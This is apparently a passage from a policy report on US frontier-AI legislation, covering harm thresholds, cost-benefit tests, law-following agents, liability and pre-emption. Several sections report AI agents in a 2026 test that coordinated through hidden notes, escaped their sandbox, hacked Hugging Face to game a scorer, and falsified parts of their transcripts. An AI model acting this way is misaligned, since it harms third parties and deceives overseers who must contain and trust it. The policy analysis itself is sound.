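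Less than two years earlier, in October 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order directing agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination and advance equity. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Supporters of either order could say they wanted unbiased AI, yet an adjustment a developer made to satisfy one might count as bias under the other. A model in service for four years could need retraining after an election even if no statute had changed.

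The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, because the First Amendment limits its power to regulate the output of private products. The order's reach is narrow, and it would not affect the casino. But if Congress put similar wording into a law covering every frontier model, each new administration could try to reinterpret it, and the effects would reach everyone who used the models.

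### Existing law as the standard

A legislature could avoid choosing new values by requiring AI to follow the laws that already bind people. Nay proposed law as a guide for aligning AI with humans in *Law Informs Code* (2022). O'Keefe and colleagues quote Nay's description of law as "the most democratic encapsulation" of what the governed value, and they turn the idea into a policy for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer as a person would. An agent would serve its user loyally, but it would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. If a casino told its agent to steal a rival's customer list, the agent would refuse.

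The idea has a precedent in the rules for human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency assumes people who act for others keep their own duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot escape the consequences of a crime by delegating it. California and New York have taken a small step in the same direction. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that both states' frontier AI laws refer to models whose conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

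O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has more legitimacy than values chosen by a company's employees. Unlike ethics, law also has known sources, in constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions, and courts that can settle disagreements about its meaning. These are strong advantages over a new statutory list of values, particularly when the wording is vague. But training remains just as hard, because an agent may fail to learn to obey the law, as it may fail to learn fairness.

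The agent also needs a way to work out what the law is. It could predict how a court would rule, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a capable agent might predict that it would win because it could hide the evidence, intimidate a juror or obtain a pardon. None of these would make the act legal, so the agent has to leave them out of its prediction. Courts also rarely hear cases about some laws that bind the government, which leaves the agent little to base a prediction on.

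**Gaps.** The casino's request is legal in Country A, so an agent that only follows the law will write the messages. Kolt and colleagues accept this kind of result and describe law as a lower bound, to which developers should add other safeguards. That is a fair reply, but choosing those safeguards reopens all the disagreement about values. Scale creates further gaps, because legislators wrote most laws with human limits in mind. A salesperson might write to a dozen former gamblers in a day, while a model could write to a million and fit each message to its reader's weaknesses. Country A could respond by banning advertisements to people who quit after heavy losses. A court could apply that ban without a theory of autonomy, because it specifies conduct instead of a value.

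**Conflicts between countries.** Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law an agent might follow, including the locations of its developer, its user, its servers and the people it affects. If the user's location determines which law applies, the casino can ignore B's ban. If the customer's location does, the agent writes only to customers in A, which seems right for gambling. For speech, however, the same rule would make a model censor an essay for any reader whose government banned it. No single rule works for both cases. Location data and up-to-date legal databases can help an agent apply the rule, but a legislature or a treaty would have to choose it, and would probably need a different one for each area of law.

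An AI agent can be too obedient to the law, because people break minor laws constantly and legislators count on some leniency. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that will not exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues adds that automatic compliance could put rarely enforced rules into effect in ways that lawmakers never intended. It also notes that whoever designs the agent has to choose between the literal words of a law and its purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues would not require perfect compliance with every law. They focus mainly on high-stakes uses and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which avoids many of the most absurd results.

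Governments have used law to organize slavery and genocide. Kolt and colleagues say that a properly aligned system would not comply with such laws, but they also recognize that letting AI choose which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law. One response is to use international human rights as a minimum standard for national law. This works best for atrocities and gives much less guidance on, say, a tax that falls unfairly on a minority with little political power.

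The case for law-following AI is strongest inside government. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, and an AI agent does not fear prison or disgrace, so the usual deterrents are weak. Human employees can also refuse an illegal order, and a government that replaced them with agents that simply follow orders would lose that protection. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore favor testing agents for obedience to law before the government deploys them in sensitive roles, but are unsure how much to demand of private developers. A US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require an agent to reject one. An agent that had to accept any interpretation the president gave it would offer little protection against an illegal order from the president.

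## Legal tests based on harm, behaviour and cost against benefit

Most recent American bills on frontier AI rely on four kinds of legal test rather than naming values. The tests concern the harm a model might do, how it behaves, the care its developer takes, and whether its benefits exceed its dangers. The FRONTIER wording below is from July 2026, and Trahan's November revision may change it.

| Test | Operative words | Where |
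|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
| List of behaviors | "deceptive techniques against its frontier developer"; "scheming behavior" | FRONTIER Act, July 2026; S. 2938, September 2025 |
| Duty of care | No published text; by report, a duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Senate draft, September 2026 |
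| Cost against benefit | "anticipated benefits" that "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk" | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ in when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, the legislature or a regulator does this before people act, while with a standard, a court does much of it afterwards, when it decides whether the speed was reasonable. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards are harder to obey and apply, because every driver has to predict what a court will decide. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the extra work when many people often face the same situation, and that standards suit rare and varied situations.

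A handful of companies release a few frontier AI models a year, and the next one may be dangerous in a way that nobody has listed. Kaplow's reasoning would seem to favor standards for products this rare and varied, but if a court can say what a standard required only after a disaster, its ruling will come too late to protect the victims.

### Counting deaths and damage

Under the July text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk must meet three conditions:

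- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- A single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property, with the model contributing materially.
- In that incident, the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

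The third condition excludes some very large accidents. Suppose a hospital chain lets a model set drug doses, and a software error kills 200 patients in one night. Nobody built a weapon, the model evaded nobody's control, and a dosing error is not normally murder or assault. The deaths would probably fall outside the definition, although there are four times as many as the threshold requires. (Murder also normally requires a particular state of mind, and the text gives courts no method for finding one in a model.)

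A series of crimes may not count either. If a model extorted $2,000 each from 600,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion, the definitions do not make clear whether this would be one incident or 600,000. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft had no single-incident limit, although the state laws did. Obernolte and Trahan added the limit in July. They also excluded "the loss of value of equity" from property damage, so a model could reduce the value of a company's shares by $50 billion without approaching the threshold.

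The numbers make this test look like a rule, and it mostly works as one after a disaster, when investigators can count the casualties. The threshold is much less precise before a disaster, when it matters most. An assessor then has to decide whether the risk of one is "foreseeable and material", and the text attaches no probability to either word. Developers also have no instrument that measures how likely a model is to kill 51 people.

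### Behavior as a warning sign

A legislature can avoid some of this forecasting by listing behavior that should worry people even when it hurts nobody. The July text requires a frontier developer to report any of four "critical safety incidents" to the Commerce Department. The report is due within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that one of these has happened:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights without authorization.
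- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that a developer must report stolen weights, a loss of control or deception even if nobody gets hurt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws tie reportable incidents more closely to actual harm. The June draft did not require harm, but it left out deception and gave developers 15 days to report.

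The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test case. The OpenAI agents killed nobody, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. But the Canary commentary would count their escape from containment as a loss of control. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report it confidentially to the government within 72 hours of finding out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI gave its account five days later. OpenAI might have argued that it never lost control of the agents, because it had set up the exercise and could end it. The July text does not define "loss of control", and the Canary Institute planned to ask the sponsors for a definition.

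The deception item exempts any evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". Without it, researchers who deliberately provoke deception in a laboratory might have to report each instance.

S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, has much broader definitions. In the text held by AGORA, scheming means "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators", whether or not this increases catastrophic risk. A coding model that falsely reports having run a test might qualify. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when its user asked for 100.

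Read literally, the second definition conflicts with other safeguards. If a law-following agent refuses an operator's order to steal a customer list, the refusal counts as a loss of control because it goes against the operator's instruction. This wording would be unworkable as a prohibition, but it does little harm in S. 2938, where it only guides what federal testers look for. Developers must join the testing program before they deploy a model, but the bill does not stop them from deploying one that does badly in the tests.

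Lists of behaviour have some of the precision of rules, but some items are more precise than others. An investigator can often establish whether someone copied a model's weights. Deception is harder to establish because it usually implies an aim to mislead, and a model's false statement may just be an error. Developers also can't report deception they haven't noticed. The Canary commentary warns that training may stop a model from trying to escape, or may just teach it to try only when nobody is watching. The government would receive fewer reports in either case.

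### A duty of care

No list can include every dangerous kind of behavior, but a general duty of care could cover what the drafters missed. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create such a duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Two Senate aides described the duty, and the senators had published no text.

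A duty of care normally means a duty to take reasonable care, the standard courts apply in negligence cases about cars, surgery and machinery. American judges sometimes explain it with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. Omitting the precaution is negligent if *C* is less than *p* × *L*. For example, a precaution that removes a 0.01 per cent chance of a $10 trillion loss saves $1 billion in expectation, so a developer that refused to spend $300 million on it would be negligent.

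The drawback is that courts decide what such a duty requires case by case, and they have decided no cases about AI catastrophes. Until they do, juries will probably judge a precaution largely by how common it is, as jurors did in the negligence study described earlier. This could excuse a great deal in an industry of a few competing companies, since a precaution that all of them skip would look unnecessary. Judges can correct for this. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although carrying them was not yet customary in the trade.

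The duty that Reuters described may also differ from reasonable care. A duty to have the goal of preventing catastrophes could be weaker than ordinary negligence law, because a developer could sincerely have that goal and pursue it incompetently. A court might instead find the duty stronger, because the description makes no allowance for cost. The senators could avoid this confusion by using the words "reasonable care".

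### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it when its precautions are good enough that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, independent verification organisations would use this benchmark in their assessments.

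A model passes the cost-benefit test when its expected benefits, *B*, are greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of a disaster and *L* is the loss it would cause. For example, using invented numbers, a model with expected benefits of $200 billion that might cause a $10 trillion disaster passes only if the probability of that disaster is below 2%.

- If the probability of the disaster is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes.
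- If the probability is 3 per cent, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails.

The result depends on whether the true figure is above or below 2 per cent. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill leaves this analysis to AI companies, which have a strong incentive to release their models. An outside assessor would review the work of the largest developers, but the company would still decide whether to release. A developer could pass without lying by choosing the lower of two defensible estimates.

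It would take a long time to learn from experience which estimate was right. If each release has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, ten releases in a row will be safe about 90 per cent of the time. If the chance is 3 per cent, they will be safe about 74 per cent of the time. Ten safe releases are therefore only slight evidence for the lower figure, and a disaster on the first release would not refute it.

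The loss is also partly a matter of opinion. Suppose the $10 trillion consists of $1 trillion of destroyed property and 750,000 deaths, valued at $12 million each. The table, which still uses invented numbers, shows how the expected loss changes with the value the assessor gives a life.

| Value of one life | Total loss | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $4.75 trillion | $47.5 billion: passes | $142.5 billion: passes |
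| $12 million | $10 trillion | $100 billion: passes | $300 billion: fails |
| $30 million | $23.5 trillion | $235 billion: fails | $705 billion: fails |

The US Department of Transportation has valued preventing a death at around $13 million in recent years. Economists derive such figures largely from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. These figures are useful for deciding whether to install a crash barrier, but they may be a poor guide to how much a country should pay to avoid losing a city. The July text doesn't specify a value or whether deaths abroad count.

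The test becomes very strict if the possible disaster is human extinction. If each life is valued at $12 million, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $96,000 trillion. A model with benefits of $200 billion would then fail if its chance of causing extinction were greater than about one in 480,000, and nobody knows how to show that a chance is that small. Assessors might therefore never pass a leading model if they took extinction seriously, but might pass almost all of them if they left it out.

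The benefits are even less certain, because the July text does not define them. A developer might count its model's whole value to the economy as a benefit, even if customers could get most of that value from a model already on sale. If the older model provides $180 billion of the $200 billion, the new one adds only $20 billion, much less than the expected loss of $100 billion. The developer could reply that a rival will soon release something just as dangerous, so blocking its model would prevent little harm. The definition does not specify which comparison to use.

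The test also weighs all the benefits against only some of the harms. A model with $200 billion in benefits, $100 billion in expected catastrophic losses and $150 billion in losses from ordinary fraud does more harm than good, but it would pass unless the assessor subtracted the fraud from the benefits. The people at risk may also not be the ones who benefit. A patient who accepts a risky drug hopes it will cure them, whereas an AI disaster could kill people who never used the model.

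### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain regulates nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil under a different standard, which requires operators to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained this standard in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

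The invented model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. If a $1 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss would fall from $100 billion to $20 billion. The British standard and ordinary negligence law would both require the precaution. The FRONTIER test would not, because the model's benefits already exceed the expected loss. This is a serious defect, because a developer with a very useful model could ignore cheap precautions and still have "acceptable" mitigation.

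British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable in all but exceptional cases, however large the benefits. Their guideline limit for members of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. The FRONTIER test has no such limit. A model with benefits of $11 trillion would pass even if it were certain to cause the $10 trillion disaster. An assessor would presumably refuse to approve it, but doing so would contradict the plain meaning of the test.

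The British standard works best where engineers have long records of failures and know which precautions help, and AI developers have little of either. But comparing one precaution with its cost is easier than estimating the total benefits of a general-purpose model. Congress could keep the present test as a minimum, require any further precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and set a maximum probability of mass death.

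The July text provides a way to fill in some of the standard beforehand, which in Kaplow's terms would turn that part into rules. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. An organisation applying for a licence to assess developers would have to propose its benchmarks and methods. However, the bill's rulemaking section does not require the Under Secretary to choose a value for a life or a method of estimating probabilities, and those choices decide the result.

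### Harms that the tests leave out

The casino that writes to former gamblers would be unlikely to fail any of these tests. Suppose a million customers lose $1,500 each, or $1.5 billion in total. The messages are legal in Country A, the casino's staff supervise the model, and the model does what they ask. This involves no catastrophic risk, no critical safety incident and no breach of a duty that concerns only catastrophes. Under the cost-benefit test, the casino's profits could even count as benefits, while the customers' losses would not count as catastrophic risk.

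Slow and scattered harms generally escape the thresholds in the same way. A bank's model might reject qualified applicants from a minority for ten years without causing anything resembling an incident. A chatbot that tilts a billion conversations slightly towards its maker's political views has bad values on almost any account, but it crosses no threshold.

The tests also do little about concentrated power. The FRONTIER definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so it would not cover a government that used a model for mass surveillance under a permissive statute. A company that used its own models to take over one industry after another might ruin its competitors without damaging any property, since a fall in the value of their shares does not count as property damage.

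S. 2938 is a partial exception because its list of adverse incidents includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Federal testers would have to estimate how likely a model is to cause this, though they would probably struggle to measure an effect on the labor market by testing one model in a laboratory. The word "and" may also mean that an incident counts only if all three are eroded. The findings would go to Congress, and the bill would not require developers to fix anything.

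Supporters of narrow tests can fairly say that other laws deal with these harms. According to its July summary, the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws, state rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting minors. A bank that discriminates breaks the law whether or not it uses a model. An AI bill that also tried to settle fairness, gambling and political bias would probably not pass.

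A narrow test has a better chance of passing. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, about seven weeks after the June draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road". Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on outside audits of AI, had criticized the June draft but called the July version "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

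This defense works well for the harm threshold and the list of incidents. Legislators who disagree about almost everything else can agree that mass deaths are bad and that a developer should report stolen weights, and a court can usually tell whether it has. The defense is much weaker for the cost-benefit test, because legislators can vote for its wording while disagreeing about what a life is worth and how much danger the public should accept to benefit a company's customers. The July text leaves these disagreements about values to developers and their assessors.

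## Should the law apply to development or to deployment?

A legislature that has chosen a test must also decide when a developer has to meet it. Some people would leave model development mostly unregulated and regulate what others do with the models. Others would put duties on the developer before anyone outside the company has access to a model. The choice also determines who has to comply, since a few laboratories build frontier models but many thousands of businesses use them.

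### The case for regulating use

The argument for regulating use runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a model does harm depends on who uses it, and for what.
2. A general-purpose model has more uses than its developer can foresee.
3. So nobody can establish that a model is safe by examining the model alone.
4. Whoever puts the model to a particular use knows the setting and can take precautions that suit it.
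5. Rules on training make research more expensive, including research that would never hurt anyone.
6. The law should therefore apply to uses.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended the third premise in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). One of their examples is a phishing email with a dangerous link. The text can be identical to an honest company's marketing, and the danger lies in the link, which the model may never see. A model that refuses to write such emails will also refuse the honest company. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defense outside the model, such as in software that scans incoming mail.

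Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, made a similar point in 2024 with the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If manufacturers had to pay for every misuse of a motor, he argued, they would stop making motors or make them too small to be useful.

A casino that uses a model to write to former gamblers illustrates the case for regulating deployment. A theater might use the same model to win back lapsed subscribers, and no test of the model would distinguish the two uses. A ban on advertising gambling to people who quit after heavy losses would protect them whichever model the casino used, and it would not affect the theater.

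The argument is much weaker for rare and very large harms. The fourth premise holds only if the user wants to prevent the harm, but sometimes the user is the person planning it. Suppose a million people have access to a model and 20 of them want to kill on a large scale. If the law stops each of them 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it stops all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A 90 per cent success rate would be excellent against fraud but disastrous against mass murder, because on average two of the 20 would not be stopped.

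The comparison with motors also assumes that the product is passive. A motor on a workbench does nothing until someone connects it, but an AI agent can take steps that nobody told it to take.

### The case for regulating development

Supporters of duties on development start from what can go wrong before release:

1. A model can do serious harm while it is still in the laboratory. Thieves may steal its weights, or the model may attack other computers during a test.
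2. The developer may use the model internally for months, or may never release it.
3. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.
4. In each of these cases, the developer is the only one who can take precautions in time.
5. A law that starts at deployment leaves those precautions to the developer's discretion.
6. For models that might do very large harm, the law should therefore apply to development.

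A developer has a commercial reason to guard weights that cost it billions of dollars, but it will normally spend only what the weights are worth to the company. If a hostile government could use them to attack power stations, the public might lose far more, and the company has no reason to spend enough to prevent that loss. The developer's commercial incentive is therefore a weak reason to doubt the fifth premise.

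The conclusion covers only models that might do very large harm, so a law of this kind still needs a threshold. The threshold also determines how much the law burdens research. No university comes near 10^26 operations. At the 10^22 that MIRI proposes, some university groups would need approval for ordinary work, and the complaint that the law burdens research would be serious.

### SB 1047

California's legislature passed a bill to regulate AI development in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047), that February. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million.

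The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting on its own also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The definition also covered other harms of similar gravity.

| Stage | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
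| Before training | Write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut it down completely |
| Before use or release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, and submit a statement of compliance |
| Afterwards | Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

"Use" meant anything beyond training and evaluating the model, so the duties in the middle row also applied to work inside the company. The shutdown requirement applied even during training. Developers of open models objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers, and Wiener limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled.

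In August, after advice from the industry, Wiener also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed the amended version by 30 to 9.

The bill split people who usually agree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it. Elon Musk also supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which wrote to the governor. Opponents included OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found, as well as Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in California's congressional delegation. Critics called the bill's wording vague and said it would strengthen the largest companies, which could most easily afford to comply. Supporters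 replied that it covered only models above its compute and spending thresholds, which the state could raise if necessary.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and gave several reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security".
- It took no account of whether a company deployed the model in a high-risk setting, used it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data.
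- Rules for such a fast-moving technology needed to be adaptable and to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

The first two reasons support different changes to the bill. If small models can be equally dangerous, California should have covered more development. The complaint about high-risk settings is the argument for regulating use instead. It would be a good objection to a law on hiring software, but SB 1047 concerned only mass casualties and comparable disasters. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it isn't deployed in a high-risk setting such as a hospital.

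Newsom was still open to some rules on developers. He wrote in the veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a lighter law on safety frameworks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A critic of SB 1047 could fairly have called harm from an unreleased model speculative in 2024, but this incident is an example of it.

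The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant to keep each agent in its own isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first trouble to May, during training. Agents began leaving each other notes in a shared service for installing software, then found a way through it to the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, before it understood what the notes meant. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board on it.

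The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag without breaking into the target. But they had read a paper about the test, and they acted as if the scorer would also check how they got the flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they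 got the flag, so they could have cheated without the attack.

METR's numbers are approximate. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. But the broad outline is reliable because it matches OpenAI's own account.

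A law that covered models only after release would not have applied to the attack, because most of it was driven by an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The company also ran the test with weaker safeguards than it puts on its products, because it wanted to find out what the models could do. No customer was involved, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

A defender of use-based rules can reasonably answer that running agents on a network is already a use, whoever does it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill on liability, similarly defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, "including a developer". The defender can also reasonably argue that the setting made the difference. With solvable tasks and no route to the internet, the same agents would probably have harmed nobody, as Narayanan and Kapoor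 would predict. Existing laws against hacking help this case less, because American computer-crime law generally requires intent and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

These answers largely support applying the law to development. If "use" includes what a developer does in its own laboratory, the law has to apply before release. The setting may have made the difference, but only OpenAI controlled it.

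Still, the attack is better evidence for rules on how developers contain and monitor their models than for rules on how they train them. There is also some evidence for rules on training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed its systems for ways to cheat during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced this behavior. A rule on containment would not remove that cause.

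### Liability for what a model does

A court can award damages for harm a model causes before or after release, so liability seems to avoid the choice between development and deployment. But it raises the questions of who should pay and what the victim must prove.

Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI could reply that no reasonable company would have foreseen hundreds of agents working together to attack a third party. That defense will be much weaker next time, because OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot".

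The SAFE AI Act draft of December 2026 would make such cases easier. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was a third party and nobody intended the attack, so the company would have a strong claim even though the main model was never on sale. A swindler's victims probably could not rely on this rule, because the swindler intends the fraudulent emails.

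Many cases will lie between these two. Suppose a construction firm tells an agent to win a contract, and the agent bribes an official. The firm intended the goal but not the means. The rule will do little good unless it covers means that no one intended, because agents will nearly always be pursuing a goal that a person gave them. Congress would also have to decide how much of the damage the firm should pay for.

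Other proposals differ mainly in how much the victim must prove:

- **Strict liability.** A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, declares the development, training and release of a frontier model "abnormally dangerous". A developer would pay for catastrophic harm even if it had been careful, and could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The Future of Life Institute argues that this would push developers to make models safe before release.
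- **Product liability.** The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- **Easier suits by third parties.** Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that Rep. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for people other than customers to sue developers.
- **A shield.** A bill described in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

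The Illinois shield is a bad deal for the public. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known danger, so a developer that was merely careless could cause a catastrophe and pay nothing, as long as it had published the required documents.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people harmed by AI sue. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, some of which did harm during testing.

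Every liability rule depends on victims finding out what happened. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to read the transcripts, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of those it evaluated. A small company with an unexplained break-in might never learn that a model was responsible. If victims trace only one attack in four to the model's developer, a developer that considers only its own costs will count only a quarter of the damage. Compulsory incident reports would help, but their scope has to be clear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a code distribution service, and suggests that uncertainty about the EU's reporting duty may be partly why.

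### Dividing power between Washington and the states

The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, used the distinction for another purpose, to put development under federal law while leaving the states their power over deployment. For three years, the draft would have pre-empted, or displaced, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". State laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud, would have remained in force.

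Such a split makes sense because a developer trains a model once, for the whole country. If Texas required something in training that California prohibited, no single model could satisfy both. A company can much more easily switch off a feature for users in one state. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that frontier development raises national security questions, while states have traditionally handled harm to consumers. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball divides power in a similar way. Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

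But the state laws on frontier models do not contradict each other in this way. They mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a developer can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest.

The draft would also have displaced more than laws on frontier models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment", including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Bullock, a lawyer, expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording.

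The precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law prevented states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, so California tried banning the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as it applied to those slaughterhouses, because it in effect regulated how they operated. If a state required that chatbots never discuss sex with children, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might use the same reasoning to treat the requirement as a rule on development and strike it down.

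Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have pre-empted a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have pre-empted Idaho's law on chatbot safety for children. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework proposed up to then, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the pre-emption. Brad Carson of ARI complained to Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling".

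In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill kept a three-year pre-emption of state law. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have overridden state AI laws.

By then the opposition was strong, and the bills of late autumn allowed states to go further. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and the bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. By December, none of the three leading bills would pre-empt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

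This makes the line between development and deployment much less important. Under the June draft, a state law on the wrong side of that line would have been void for three years. If Congress passes one of the newer bills, states can add duties on either side, and a company unsure where the line falls can comply with both sets of rules. That will cost developers more, particularly if states impose conflicting duties.

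### Fine-tuning, internal agents and open weights

The June draft's definition of development does not specify whether a fine-tuned version of a released model is a new model. If it is, the fine-tuning came before deployment and counts as development. If it is still the old model, the fine-tuning came after deployment. American Action Forum points out that updates and fine-tuning continue throughout a model's life, so this question would come up routinely. A developer could call the result a new model to avoid strict state law, or the old model to avoid strict federal law.

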